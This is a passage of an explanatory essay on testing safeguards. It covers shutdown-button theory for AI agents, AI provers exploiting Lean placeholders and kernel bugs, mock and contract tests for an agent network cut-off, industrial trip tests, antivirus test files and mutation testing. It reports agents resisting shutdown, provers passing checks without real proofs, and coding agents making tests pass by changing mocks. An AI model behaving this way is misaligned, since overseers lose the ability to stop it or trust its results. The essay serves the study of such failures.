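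An AI prover may also pass the check without proving anything. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites an audit that rejected 19 of 44 accepted proofs because they used a placeholder that makes Lean assume the result. Such placeholders are easy to look for, but *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes a bug that made them harder to notice by suppressing the usual warning. At least three proofs claimed for the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had benefited from the bug.

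In July 2026, Lean's developers fixed two faults in its kernel, the small core that checks proofs. Either fault could make the kernel accept any statement, including a false one. Patrick Hulin found the first with the help of an AI model, and it did not affect the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs, according to the release notes from Lean (2026). The second fault defeated that procedure. An AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, exposed it, and the developers had a fix ready an hour after the report, according to a postmortem quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

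A second, separately written checker did not have this fault. But Lean (2026) warns that one false proof can exploit different faults in two checkers, and Ramana Kumar demonstrated this. Even if two checkers would rarely fail together by accident, they give less protection against an author who looks for a fault in each. One of the two bettors in *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* expects AI companies to unintentionally train models to look for such faults, by rewarding them for proofs that a checker accepts.

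An AI-written proof of a cut-off still has some value. The company can keep the description short enough for people to read, have several checkers examine the proof, and make sure that the agent subject to the cut-off wrote neither the description nor the proof.

### Agents that accept shutdown

The proofs so far treat the agent as a source of arbitrary events. Researchers have also studied whether designers could give an agent goals that leave it no reason to resist being stopped. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) uses a simple model in which an agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent always chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number measuring how well an outcome meets its goals. It should shut down if the programmers press the button and do its ordinary task if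 they don't. It should not try to prevent or cause the press, and any new agents it builds should obey the button too.

The obvious design rewards the agent for doing the task if nobody presses the shutdown button, and for shutting down if somebody does. The second reward is hard to set. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth c, and the chance of a press is one half. Leaving the button alone is then worth 5 + c/2 on average. If the agent can block the button for a penalty of 1, blocking is worth 9, so the agent will block whenever c is below 8. If it can make the programmers press the button, it will do so whenever c is above 10. As the penalty for blocking shrinks, the safe range narrows towards exactly 10.

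The repair recalculates the second reward for every action so that the two cases always have equal expected value. Soares and colleagues proved that such an agent will shut down when told to and will give up nothing to change the chance of a button press. They also proved that it fails in two other ways.

First, the agent will make no effort to ensure that its subordinates obey the shutdown button. If it writes software for construction machinery and adding a shutdown function would take any effort, it leaves the function out. The helper program in the network example posed the same problem, but here the cause is the agent's goals.

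Second, the agent plans as if nobody will press the button, so it treats a press as a way to rule out bad outcomes. Suppose it gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5. But the agent calculates that building an arm to press the button on tails is worth 10, because only heads would then leave the button unpressed, so it builds the arm.

Soares and colleagues left the problem open. They thought better reasoning about cause and effect might fix the second failure, but the first seemed built into the method.

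Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), studied the narrower danger that an agent learns from past interruptions to avoid new ones. In their example, a robot gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying one in from outside. When it rains, staff switch the robot off and carry it in. If it rains half the time, a trip outside earns an average reward of 0.5, so the robot learns to stay inside.

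Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. Q-learning, a standard method, updates its estimates using the best action available next, even if an interruption forces a different one, so in the limit it learns to act as if no further interruption will come. A related method, Sarsa, uses the action actually taken, so interruptions distort what it learns, though a small change to Sarsa fixes this. The proofs assume that the agent can reach every situation from every other, keeps exploring indefinitely, and escapes some interruptions. Orseau and Armstrong also proved a weaker result for an idealised agent in a much wider class of environments.

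The main limitation is that the paper does not establish whether the result extends to methods that adjust the agent's behaviour directly, which developers commonly use to train language models. The theorem also covers only what an agent learns from being interrupted, so it does not apply to an agent that reads about its coming shutdown in an email and works out what to do.

In the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues published in 2017, the agent accepts shutdown because it is unsure what people want. To use invented numbers again, suppose it thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to a person and a 40% chance of −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If it lets the person decide, and the person reliably allows the good action and stops the bad one, the average is 6, so the agent prefers to leave the off switch working.

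That preference depends on how well the person judges and how uncertain the agent is. If the person decides wrongly more than 40% of the time, the agent does better by acting at once. If the agent becomes certain that the action is good, it gains nothing by waiting. Soares and colleagues had already raised a deeper objection to relying on such uncertainty. An agent built to maximise people's satisfaction might be unsure which drugs satisfy them most and study the matter carefully, but it would still resist programmers who tried to stop it drugging people. The programmers' mistake was in their instructions for learning what people want, and the agent has no doubts about those instructions.

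In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), Thornley proved a more general result about an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, prevent it from being pressed, or press it. Five of the theorem's six assumptions are standard principles of consistent preference and planning. The sixth is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering with the button, not about the tampering itself. Under these conditions, an agent that even slightly prefers what it expects from continuing to run over what it expects from shutdown will reliably prevent the press, while an agent with the opposite preference will cause it.

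In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein (2024) proposes giving an agent the goal of being shut down. If the agent learned to escape human control, it would switch itself off, so its shutdown would act as a tripwire for dangerous abilities. Soares and colleagues had objected that an agent unable to reach its shutdown button could do harm to make people press it. Goldstein considers this problem less serious than they did.

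### The 2026 reassessment

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, asks whether these results support the claim that AI could cause an existential catastrophe because people could not shut it down. Thorstad finds no error in the theorems but argues that their assumptions are doubtful in the case that matters most.

The main objection is to Thornley's sixth assumption. When a person urgently asks an agent to stop, the agent learns that continuing may be very harmful. If it has any concern for human preferences, it may then expect a better outcome from shutting down than from continuing. It may also care whether it obeys or defies the request. Thornley's theorem still applies to agents with no such concern, but then somebody has to show that training produces them.

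Thorstad makes a similar objection to a theorem by Krakovna and Kramár about situations that an agent never met in training. For each set of goals that would make the agent accept shutdown in such a situation, Krakovna and Kramár construct others, equally consistent with its training, that would make it avoid shutdown. If all these sets are equally likely, the agent will probably not accept shutdown. Thorstad argues that they are not equally likely, because current AI systems apply what they have learned to new situations. For example, a system that has learned not to steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

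These are reasonable objections to treating the theorems as forecasts, but they are less reassuring about whether real systems will accept shutdown. Thorstad considers only requests to stop actions that would lead to an existential catastrophe, where the reason for the request is strongest, but a company may need to stop an agent that is merely deleting the wrong files. Thorstad also grants that some current systems have resisted shutdown in experiments. The claim that concern for human preferences will carry over to new situations is also empirical, and no theorem establishes it.

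Thorstad also describes a drawback of one proposed solution. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs, so that they gain nothing by avoiding shutdown. In one example, an agent on a grid has two steps to collect coins, or five if it first moves onto a button that delays its shutdown. An ordinary agent learns to delay the shutdown and take more coins. The trained agent does so only about half the time, however many coins the longer run offers, so it collects fewer on average. Thorstad calls this loss a safety tax. The designers partly intended it, since they wanted an agent that would not work to extend its own run. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on how likely ordinary agents are to resist shutdown, which cannot be determined from the theorems.

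### Guaranteed safe AI

Proposals for "guaranteed safe AI" aim to prove much more than that a cut-off works. Developers would write a mathematical model of the world and a specification of acceptable outcomes, and an AI system could act only after a verifier had confirmed a proof that the action met the specification. Supporters argue that testing can never give enough assurance about a system more capable than its testers, and that AI can now supply the proofs. Critics answer that nobody can write the model or the specification accurately enough for an AI that deals with people and institutions.

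Progress since 2025 has helped the supporters with one part of the plan, finding proofs. The newsletter *July-October 2025 Progress in Guaranteed Safe AI* covers, for example, a system that combines a language model with a conventional proof-search tool, and AI provers have since become far stronger. But the faults in IronFleet, libcrux and lean-zip were mostly in specifications and in assumptions about the surroundings, and those programs only move, encrypt or compress data. Harm to people would be much harder to specify. Soares and colleagues pointed out that even "shut down" is hard to define for an agent in charge of building work, because stopping heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby.

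How far the method can go depends on what the description has to include:

| Claim | What the description must include | Prospect of a useful proof |
|---|---|---|
| After a trip, the gateway holds no open connection | The gateway's states and events | Good |
| After a trip, nothing the agent started is still running | Every process, scheduled task and password it could use | Possible in a closed system with few parts |
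| The agent will not try to get round the cut-off | What the AI model has learned, in every situation it could meet | None at present for a large language model |
| Messages to permitted addresses do no harm | How outside people and computers will respond | Poor, except for very restricted messages |

The first two claims are about the cut-off around the AI model, and their proofs hold even if the model is hostile. The third is about the model's behaviour. Shutdown theory shows which goals would make an idealised agent behave correctly, but no known method can prove that a trained language model has those goals. A company can therefore have a sound proof of its cut-off while knowing little about the model.

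The proof of the cut-off assumes that all traffic passes through the gateway, that an order to close a connection closes it, and that the software in use matches the description. The company can test each assumption with a harmless program in place of the agent. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that tests a proof's assumptions, not the proved code, and it detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. They designed it after finding those bugs, so it may do less well on new ones.

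## Simulated signals, mocks and partial tests

Operators can rarely trigger a whole shutdown system while the plant is running, so they usually test it in parts. A technician may feed in a false reading one day and move a valve on another. Software developers do something similar when they replace part of a program with a substitute. These tests avoid the harm, but they can miss failures that occur only when the parts operate together.

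### False readings and part-closed valves

To test a high-pressure shutdown, a technician can isolate the pressure sensor from the process, connect a hand pump, and raise the pressure until the logic unit sends the shutdown command. A bypass keeps the command from reaching the valve, so this tests the sensor and the logic unit but not the valve. If the technician instead feeds a false electrical signal into the wire behind the sensor, only the logic unit is tested. Neither test shows whether the opening between the process and the sensor is blocked, so Control Global's *How to develop SIF proof tests* lists that as a separate check.

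A partial-stroke test moves a valve 10–20% of its travel, which is enough to show that it isn't stuck but too little to stop the flow. The test doesn't show whether the valve would close fully and seal tightly. Even a full closure during a plant shutdown is easier than one in an emergency, because no pressure pushes against the valve. To compensate, engineers fit a stronger actuator than the valve should need and compare the valve's closing time with earlier tests. A valve that closes more slowly each year may be wearing out, even if it still passes.

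Nuclear plants sometimes test their shutdown electronics with very short pulses, according to Inst Tools' *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems*. A technician injects a pulse at the sensor and checks that a matching pulse leaves the shutdown logic. The pulse ends before the shutdown device can respond, so the reactor keeps running. This tests the electronics from the point of injection to the shutdown order, but not the device that carries out the order.

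The test button on a household residual-current device exercises all three functions. The device compares the current flowing out to the appliances with the current returning. If they differ, some current may be flowing to earth through a person, and the device cuts the power. The button sends a small current through a resistor along a path that bypasses one side of the comparison, so the device detects a real imbalance, decides and opens its contacts. But the test current may be larger than the smallest leak the device should catch, and the test doesn't measure response time. A more complete test is practical here because a needless stop leaves the household without power for only a few seconds.

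### Salem: two devices on one breaker

Testing a safeguard in parts is harder when two parts can do the same job. At the Salem nuclear station in New Jersey, opening either of two circuit breakers would drop the control rods and stop the reactor. Each breaker had two devices that could open it, an undervoltage device that acted when it lost power and a shunt device that acted when it received power. The automatic protection system operated only the undervoltage device, but an operator's manual trip operated both.

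On 25 February 1983 the water in one of Unit 1's steam generators fell too low. The protection system sent a shutdown signal, but neither breaker opened. An operator shut the reactor down by hand 25 seconds later, according to a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) summary. Both breakers had also failed three days earlier, but they had opened when an operator tripped the reactor manually. Staff therefore did not discover the earlier failure until they re-examined a computer printout on 26 February.

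*Salem Restart Evaluation* (Dircks, 1983) attributes the failures mainly to wear in the undervoltage devices, made worse by poor lubrication and maintenance. The manual trip concealed the fault because an open breaker looks the same whichever device opened it. A test that operates both devices at once can conceal a fault in the same way. Rosa, an NRC branch chief, later pointed out that a July 1981 NRC circular had recommended testing the two devices separately.

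Salem's routine tests did separate them. Technicians tripped each breaker through its undervoltage device every two months, and in August 1982 a breaker on Unit 2 failed such a test. Another failed during a real shutdown in January 1983. Staff then cleaned, lubricated and adjusted the devices on Unit 1, and both its breakers worked on 20 February, two days before they failed together. So the trouble was only partly a matter of separation, because a device that is close to sticking can still pass a test that records only whether the breaker opens.

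The NRC's new requirements addressed both weaknesses. Technicians had to test the undervoltage devices, the shunt devices and the manual switches separately before each start-up. They also had to measure forces every six months. If an undervoltage device pushed with less than twice the force its breaker required, the breaker counted as inoperable, even if it had opened. These measurements could reveal wear before it caused a failure.

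The NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983) required other plants with the same type of breaker to test the undervoltage device on its own within 24 hours. NRC staff also found that generic procedures for testing these breakers left out the control room's manual trip, which had shut Salem down both times.

Salem's owner proposed exercising the shunt devices every week, but Houston (1983), in *Proposed Scram Breaker Test Frequencies at Salem Unit 1*, warned that testing this often might do more harm than good. During a test, a bypass breaker replaced the one under test and took its signal from the same logic as the remaining breaker, so a single failure in that logic could prevent an automatic shutdown.

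Houston also estimated how often to test the breakers. If the two breakers failed independently, a test every 35 days would meet the NRC's target. When Houston treated the pair as one unit and counted Salem as one failure in 250 reactor-years, the interval fell to six days. These were rough estimates, but Salem had just shown that the breakers could fail together.

### Deepwater Horizon: two pods, two coils

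The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon had duplicates inside duplicates: two control pods, and in each pod two coils, either of which could open a critical valve. Given the wiring faults in both pods, the result of a test would have depended on how finely the tester divided the system:

| Test | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both pods together, with fresh batteries | Pass | The blue pod works and conceals the fault in the yellow one |
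| Yellow pod alone, with both coils powered | Fail | The coils oppose each other |
| Each yellow coil alone | Pass, twice | Either coil can open the valve |
| Blue pod alone, with a fresh battery | Pass | The wiring has not yet drained the battery |

Because the first test is too coarse and the third too fine, engineers have to test each duplicate path alone, with everything in that path running as it would in an emergency. They would still miss the blue pod's fault unless they also checked the battery after it had been in place for some time.

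### Stubs, fakes, mocks and dry runs

Programmers use similar substitutes. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, distinguish several kinds, though many developers call them all mocks:

- A stub returns prepared answers, much like a false sensor reading.
- A fake is a simplified version that works, such as a list in memory in place of a database.
- A mock, in the strict sense, also records its calls.

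*Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the record of calls matters. A program sends a bank a request to authorise a card payment and should try again only if the request times out. The test replaces the bank with a mock that times out once and then approves. A correct program makes two requests. A faulty one makes a third after the approval. Both programs report a successful payment, so the test can detect the fault only by counting the requests.

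A dry run replaces only the action. The safeguard processes real activity and records the action it would have taken, without taking it. A dry run of the network cut-off would test the monitor and the rule on live traffic and show how often they would stop an agent needlessly, but it would not show whether the cut-off can stop anything.

### A mock test of the network cut-off

The Python test below checks the rule that stops an agent when it contacts an address not on its list. The test uses a mock in place of the runtime, the software that starts and stops agents.

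```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

def test_cutoff():
    runtime = Mock()
    cutoff = Cutoff(allowed=["package-server"], runtime=runtime)

    cutoff.connection_opened("agent-7", "package-server")
    runtime.stop.assert_not_called()

    cutoff.connection_opened("agent-7", "unknown-server")
    runtime.stop.assert_called_once_with("agent-7")
```

The test first sends the cut-off a simulated report of a connection to a permitted server and checks that the cut-off does nothing. It then simulates a report of a forbidden connection and checks that the cut-off sends the runtime exactly one command to stop the right agent. The test needs no agent or network, so developers can run it after every code change.

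It exercises only the decision. The test itself reports the connections, so the monitor never runs, and the mock receives the stop order, so nothing stops. The real cut-off could fail in any of these ways while the test passes:

- The runtime's developers have renamed the `stop` command. Python's standard mock accepts any command, including one that no longer exists.
- The runtime identifies agents by number and does not recognise "agent-7".
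- The runtime refuses the order because the cut-off lacks permission.
- The runtime reports success while the agent's work continues, as Joshi's harness did.
- The monitor misses the connection, so the rule never runs.

Developers can catch the first fault by making the mock copy the real runtime's list of commands. They can catch the others only by testing with the real component.

### Contract tests

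A contract test checks whether a real component behaves as its mock assumes. For the runtime, it could go as follows:

1. Start a harmless program that writes the time to a file every second, and have it start a helper that does the same.
2. Order the runtime to stop the program, using the cut-off's own account and permissions.
3. Two seconds later, check from outside the runtime that both processes have gone and neither file is growing.
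4. Repeat the order with an unknown agent name, and then from an account without permission, and record the errors.

The developers then let the mock return only answers that the real runtime has given. They should repeat the contract test whenever the runtime changes, because mocks can stop matching the real code, as Hora and Robbes warn. The monitor needs its own contract test, in which a program in the sandbox opens a real connection and the developers check what the monitor reports.

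A contract test covers only the behaviour that somebody thought to include. If the developers forget that an agent can schedule a task for later, both the mock and the contract test will omit this ability.

### Errors in error handling

The errors recorded in step 4 deserve separate tests because the code that responds to errors rarely runs. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2014) examines a random sample of 198 serious failures that users reported in five systems for storing or processing data on many computers. Of these, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they affected most or all users. In 92% of the catastrophic failures, the software correctly signalled an error that need not have been serious, then handled it wrongly. Wrong error handling played a part in only 25% of the other failures.

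The researchers judged that simple tests or checks of error-handling code could have caught the faults behind 58% of the catastrophic failures. This figure has two parts:

- In 35%, the mistake was trivial. Most often the code ignored the error or merely logged it. Sometimes it shut down the whole system over an error that did not call for this. In one case a programmer had left a "TODO" note where the response should have been, and the fault took down a cluster of 4,000 machines.
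- In 23%, spotting the mistake required some knowledge of the system, but any test that ran the faulty lines would have exposed it.

Mocks suit such tests because they can produce a rare error on demand. In one failure of the HBase database, the faulty code ran only when a server died at a particular moment, and it then shut down the entire cluster. A tester might wait years for this to happen by chance, but a mock that returned the error directly would expose the fault every time.

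A test of the network cut-off could use a mock runtime that rejects the stop order. To pass, the cut-off would have to block all the agent's traffic and alert a person.

Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample contains only failures, so it does not show how often error handling works. It is also easier to name the right test after a failure than before it. But for the second group, testers could have found the faults by running every line of the error-handling code, without having to guess the sequence of events.

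### Tests written by AI agents

AI coding agents now write many software tests, but they often leave error-handling code untested. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,882 sets of changes that agents submitted to Java and Python projects. Of those that changed the program, only 49.6% also changed the tests. In the projects whose tests the researchers could run, the tests missed 81% of the new Python lines in error-handling blocks. The figure for Java was 86%, but it is based on only 43 lines.

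Agents also use mocks more often than other contributors. Hora and Robbes analysed more than 1.2 million code changes made by developers and agents in 2025. Among the changes that touched tests, 36% of those made by agents added mocks, compared with 26% of the rest. Some of this gap may reflect the kinds of projects that use agents. Within the projects where agents were most active, the typical shares were 36% and 28%, and where agents were less active the difference was negligible. The study did not measure whether the extra mocks were inappropriate.

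Ning and colleagues come closer to measuring quality. They removed the mocks from 165 sets of tests and had AI models and agents write new ones. On the Java tasks, the model DeepSeek-v4-pro produced passing tests 44% of the time on its own. With agent software that let it run and revise its tests, the rate rose to between 71% and 89%.

Higher pass rates did not consistently come with more faithful mocks. On the Python tasks, the researchers compared the mocks' prepared answers with those in the reference tests, using a score that penalises both missing and wrong answers. DeepSeek scored 64% alone and about 50% with the agent software. Some of the drop may come from agents that ran out of time and delivered nothing, but the answers that other agents delivered were also less accurate.

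One likely reason is that an agent can make a failing test pass by changing the mock. So if an agent writes the mock tests for a cut-off, the company should have someone else write the contract tests.

### How the parts add up

Tests of the parts can support a statistical claim about the whole. Suppose the monitor, the rule and the runtime fail on demand with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, and each passes n tests without a failure. The chance that all these tests pass is about e^(−n(p₁ + p₂ + p₃)), which is below 5% when the sum of the probabilities exceeds 3/n. If the cut-off can fail only when one of its parts fails, its PFD is no higher than that sum. So 300 tests of each part without a failure support the same 1% bound as 300 such tests of the whole cut-off.

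This calculation is valid only if the tests resemble real demands and every possible fault lies within one of the parts. Faults in the connections between parts violate the second condition. For example, a plant may test a logic unit up to its output terminal and a valve from its control box, but leave the cable between them untested. Control Global therefore advises engineers to make partial tests overlap so that they cover the whole function.

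Two overlapping tests would cover the connections in the network cut-off:

- In the first, a harmless program opens a real forbidden connection. The real monitor and rule respond, and a mock runtime receives the stop order.
- In the second, the tester sends the rule a false report of a forbidden connection, and the real runtime stops the harmless program.

Both tests include the rule. The first covers its connection to the monitor, so it would catch a monitor that reports agents by name to a rule that takes numbers. The second covers its connection to the runtime, so it would catch a rule that sends its commands to the wrong machine.

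Overlapping tests still miss faults that appear only when everything runs at once. Suppose the gateway blocks all traffic as soon as it detects a forbidden connection, and the stop order has to travel through the same gateway. In the first test, the order goes to a mock on the same machine, bypassing the gateway. In the second, no real connection opens, so the gateway stays open and the order gets through. Both tests always pass, but the real cut-off always fails because the gateway blocks the stop order.

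Delays can cause a similar problem. If the monitor is allowed three seconds and the runtime two, both can meet their limits while the cut-off misses a four-second deadline. Engineers can prevent this by adding up the worst delays, but only if they know that the parts don't slow one another down.

A single end-to-end run with the harmless program would reveal the blocked stop order. A few such runs can find faults that occur every time, while tests of the parts are easy to repeat often enough to find rare ones. Control Global recommends a similar mix for industrial plants, with one end-to-end test at the start and more during planned shutdowns, even if the partial tests overlap. Inst Tools describes how operators can make the later tests more realistic at little extra cost by having the safeguard shut the plant down when they are about to do so anyway.

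## Harmless stand-ins for the hazard

A stand-in replaces the hazard, whereas a mock replaces something around the safeguard, such as the runtime that stops an agent. With a stand-in, the real safeguard can detect, decide and act in its normal surroundings. The main doubt is whether the safeguard would receive the same signals from the real hazard.

### The antivirus test file

Releasing a real virus in the office would be a meaningful test of a company's antivirus software, but EICAR's *Download Anti Malware Testfile* compares it to setting fire to the dustbin to see whether the smoke detector works. EICAR, a European institute for antivirus research, offers a harmless file that most antivirus products react to as if it were a virus. The file dates from the early 1990s and consists of 68 ordinary characters, few enough to read out over the telephone. Running it only displays a message containing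 the file's name.

If the scanner reacts to the test file, it is running, and the tester can check that the alarm reaches the right people. EICAR also supplies the file in a compressed archive and in a nested archive, to test how deeply the scanner searches. AMTSO's *Verify if your desktop security software detects drive-by downloads of malware* starts downloading the file as soon as a browser opens the page. If the download succeeds, the scanner is probably not checking downloads.

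A pass does not show that the scanner would detect real malware, new or old. Scanners recognise the test file by its exact characters, but they find much real malware through general patterns and suspicious behaviour. AMTSO, which sets standards for antivirus testing, would rather people called the file an "installation check". AMTSO's *The Use and Misuse of Test Files in Anti-Malware Testing* (2016) adds that a failure can be ambiguous too, because products don't have to detect the file.

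Giving a stand-in special treatment can weaken the safeguard. Someone wrote a worm, Bat/Bwg.a, that began with the test file's 68 characters, and many scanners labelled it as the test file. In 2003 EICAR and the antivirus companies tightened the test file's definition so that only a few blank characters may follow the 68. Virus simulators caused a different problem, because some testers used them to compare products. The companies had to add detection of harmless simulated viruses to avoid losing marks, which could raise their scores without improving protection.

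The end-to-end test of the network cut-off needs no special treatment, because the same rule should stop both the harmless program and a real escape. A company could run that test once a day.

Frequent checks of this kind are most useful for safeguards that can fail without anyone noticing. In August 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, that it had not noticed earlier, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). If the classifier was not running on some of the traffic, a daily harmless test message on each route would have exposed the gap within a day.

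### Threat images in luggage scans

Airports use stand-ins to test security officers. Threat image projection software occasionally inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. The software reveals that the threat was artificial if the officer raises the alarm, and records a miss if the officer lets the bag through. Many airports use these records to measure how well officers detect threats, as Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe, and many countries require airports to use the software.

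The method tests whether an officer sees a threat and decides correctly. It doesn't test the scanner, because the software adds the threat after the scan, or the bag search that should follow. A covert test, in which someone carries a fake bomb or a banned weapon through the checkpoint, can also test the scanner and the search. ABC News reported in 2015 that US government testers had got such items past airport security in 67 of 70 attempts. That figure covers whole checkpoints, so it does not measure how well officers read X-ray images.

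A single officer's score is also imprecise. If an officer finds 85 of 100 projected threats, the 95% confidence interval for their true detection rate is 76% to 91%. The images also vary in difficulty, because a threat is harder to recognise from an unusual angle, behind other objects or in a cluttered bag. Managers can therefore compare two officers fairly only if both have seen similar images.

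Screeners who rated a representative sample of the images judged that 24% had visible artefacts, such as traces of the editing. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, warn that artificial-looking images could make the method less effective. An artefact might raise scores by giving the threat away, or lower them by making a bomb look less like a bomb. In a small experiment with 12 officers, the detection rate depended on which software had merged the threat into the bag.

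### Do planted targets change the search?

People miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner on each picture when tools were rare, because "nothing there" was nearly always the right answer.

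Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that many of these misses were hasty key presses. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they let volunteers correct their last answer, and most of the effect disappeared. But Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) later found a large effect among radiologists doing their normal work. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, they added 50 mammograms showing cancer to a hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, too few to make cancer noticeably more common. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same images in a session where half of the cases had cancer, they missed 12%.

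The hospital experiment is also a model of how to use stand-ins. The researchers planted cases of real cancer at a low rate among the radiologists' usual cases. A separate test session with many cancers would have made screening look much safer than it was.

Threat image projection can't avoid this problem entirely, because it makes threats more common. Without it, an officer might work for years without seeing a bomb, so the recorded score probably overstates how well officers would do if the projections stopped. But the projections don't stop. They are part of the safeguard as well as a test of it, so the relevant detection rate is the one officers achieve while expecting them.

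Mitroff and Biggs (2014), in *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, analysed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport screening. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%. Game players are not trained officers, but the result suggests that practice on common targets gives little protection against very rare ones, such as a new kind of bomb that is missing from the image library.

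### Planted faults in software

Fault seeding uses stand-ins to measure a search for software faults. A developer plants known faults in a program, and testers look for faults without knowing which ones are planted. Suppose the developer plants 20 and the testers find 16 of them, along with 40 real faults. They found 80% of the planted faults, so if they also found 80% of the real ones, the program had:

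40 ÷ (16/20) = 50 real faults

So about ten are still there. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many of the next catch are marked.

With only 20 planted faults, chance alone leaves a wide margin. Finding 16 of 20 is consistent with a true detection rate between 56% and 94%, which puts the total anywhere from 42 to 71. More planted faults would narrow the range, but they would not help with the main assumption, that real faults are as easy to find as planted ones. If real faults are harder, the estimate is too low:

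| How easy a real fault is to find, compared with a planted one | Share of real faults found | Real faults in all | Still hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally easy | 80% | 50 | 10 |
| Three quarters as easy | 60% | 67 | 27 |
| Half as easy | 40% | 100 | 60 |

The testers would see 16 planted faults and 40 real ones in every row, so they need other evidence to tell which row applies to them.

The method can also support a claim that no real faults remain. Suppose the testers find all 19 planted faults and no real ones. If real faults are no harder to find than planted ones, a single real fault would have had a one in 20 chance of being the last of the 20 found, so the testers can be 95% confident that the program has no real faults.

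### Mutation testing

Mutation testing plants faults automatically. A tool makes a small change to a program, such as replacing "greater than" with "less than" or deleting a line, and runs the program's tests on the altered version, called a mutant. If any test fails, the tests have detected the mutant. The tool repeats this for thousands of mutants and reports the share that the tests detect. Some changes don't affect what the program does, so no test could detect them, and someone may have to identify these by hand.

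For the network cut-off, a mutant that never sends the stop order would fail the earlier mock test. A mutant that stops the first agent that breaks the rule but ignores every later one would pass, because the test involves only one agent. The developers would then learn that they need a test with two.

The best-known evidence that mutants resemble real faults is *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* by Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014). They collected 357 real faults from five open-source Java programs and compared tests that could detect each fault with tests that could not. For 73% of the faults, the tests that detected the real fault also detected more of the common kinds of mutant. Better mutation tools could have covered another 10%. The remaining 17% had no counterpart among the mutants, often because the programmer had chosen the wrong algorithm, a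 mistake that no small edit would imitate.

*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) reported less encouraging results. A larger set of tests tends to detect more mutants and more real faults simply because it is larger. After controlling for size, the study found only a weak correlation between mutation scores and real fault detection, although tests with very high scores did find clearly more real faults. A low score is therefore a good reason to write more tests, but a high one is a poor estimate of how many real faults the tests would catch.

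Mutation can also fail to reveal missing code, because a tool can alter only code that exists. If the developers of the cut-off forgot about helper programs, the tests could detect every mutant while the real cut-off left every helper running.

### Harmless proxies for dangerous tasks

AI developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, and researchers test this with standard lists of such requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that the requests in two widely used lists, AdvBench and HarmBench, rely heavily on words with obvious criminal meanings, which real wrongdoers would probably avoid. A model may therefore refuse because of the wording rather than the harm, much as a scanner reacts to the 68 characters of the test file.

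Many of the requests are also near-copies of one another. By one measure of similarity, only about 11% of AdvBench's 520 requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. This repetition weakens the bound given by the rule of three. If a model refuses 520 independent requests, its failure rate on requests of that kind is below about 0.6%, with 95% confidence. If only 60 of the requests are different, the bound rises to 5%.

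A proxy task tests whether a model would give dangerous help if it did not refuse. Researchers cannot ask volunteers to build a biological weapon, so they give them a harmless task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend comparing people working alone, the AI alone, and people working with the AI. The uplift is the performance of people with the AI divided by that of people alone. If 4% of people complete a task alone and 20% complete it with the AI, the uplift is 5.

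Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a trial of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that resembled work on a virus. Some could use AI models and the internet, and others only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference well within chance. The models had done well on written biology tests, so those tests were a poor guide to what novices could do with them in the laboratory.

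The trial is strong evidence against a large uplift on those tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a fivefold uplift as a level of concern, and at that level about a third of the AI group would have succeeded. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and current models are much more capable. The trial also doesn't show whether success at the harmless tasks predicts success at the dangerous one.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose to check that last step indirectly. Researchers would rate tasks on many features and use the ratings to calculate how similar the tasks are. A proxy would have to predict performance on similar safe tasks before anyone used it to judge a dangerous one. They suggest a modest threshold, requiring the proxy to explain more than a quarter of the variation in performance (an R² above 0.25). Even then, nobody could ethically check the extrapolation from the safe tasks to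 the dangerous one.

### AI models with planted flaws

An audit of an AI model is also a safeguard, meant to find harmful goals or habits before the model goes into use. To test the auditors, researchers train a model to have a hidden flaw and see who can find it.
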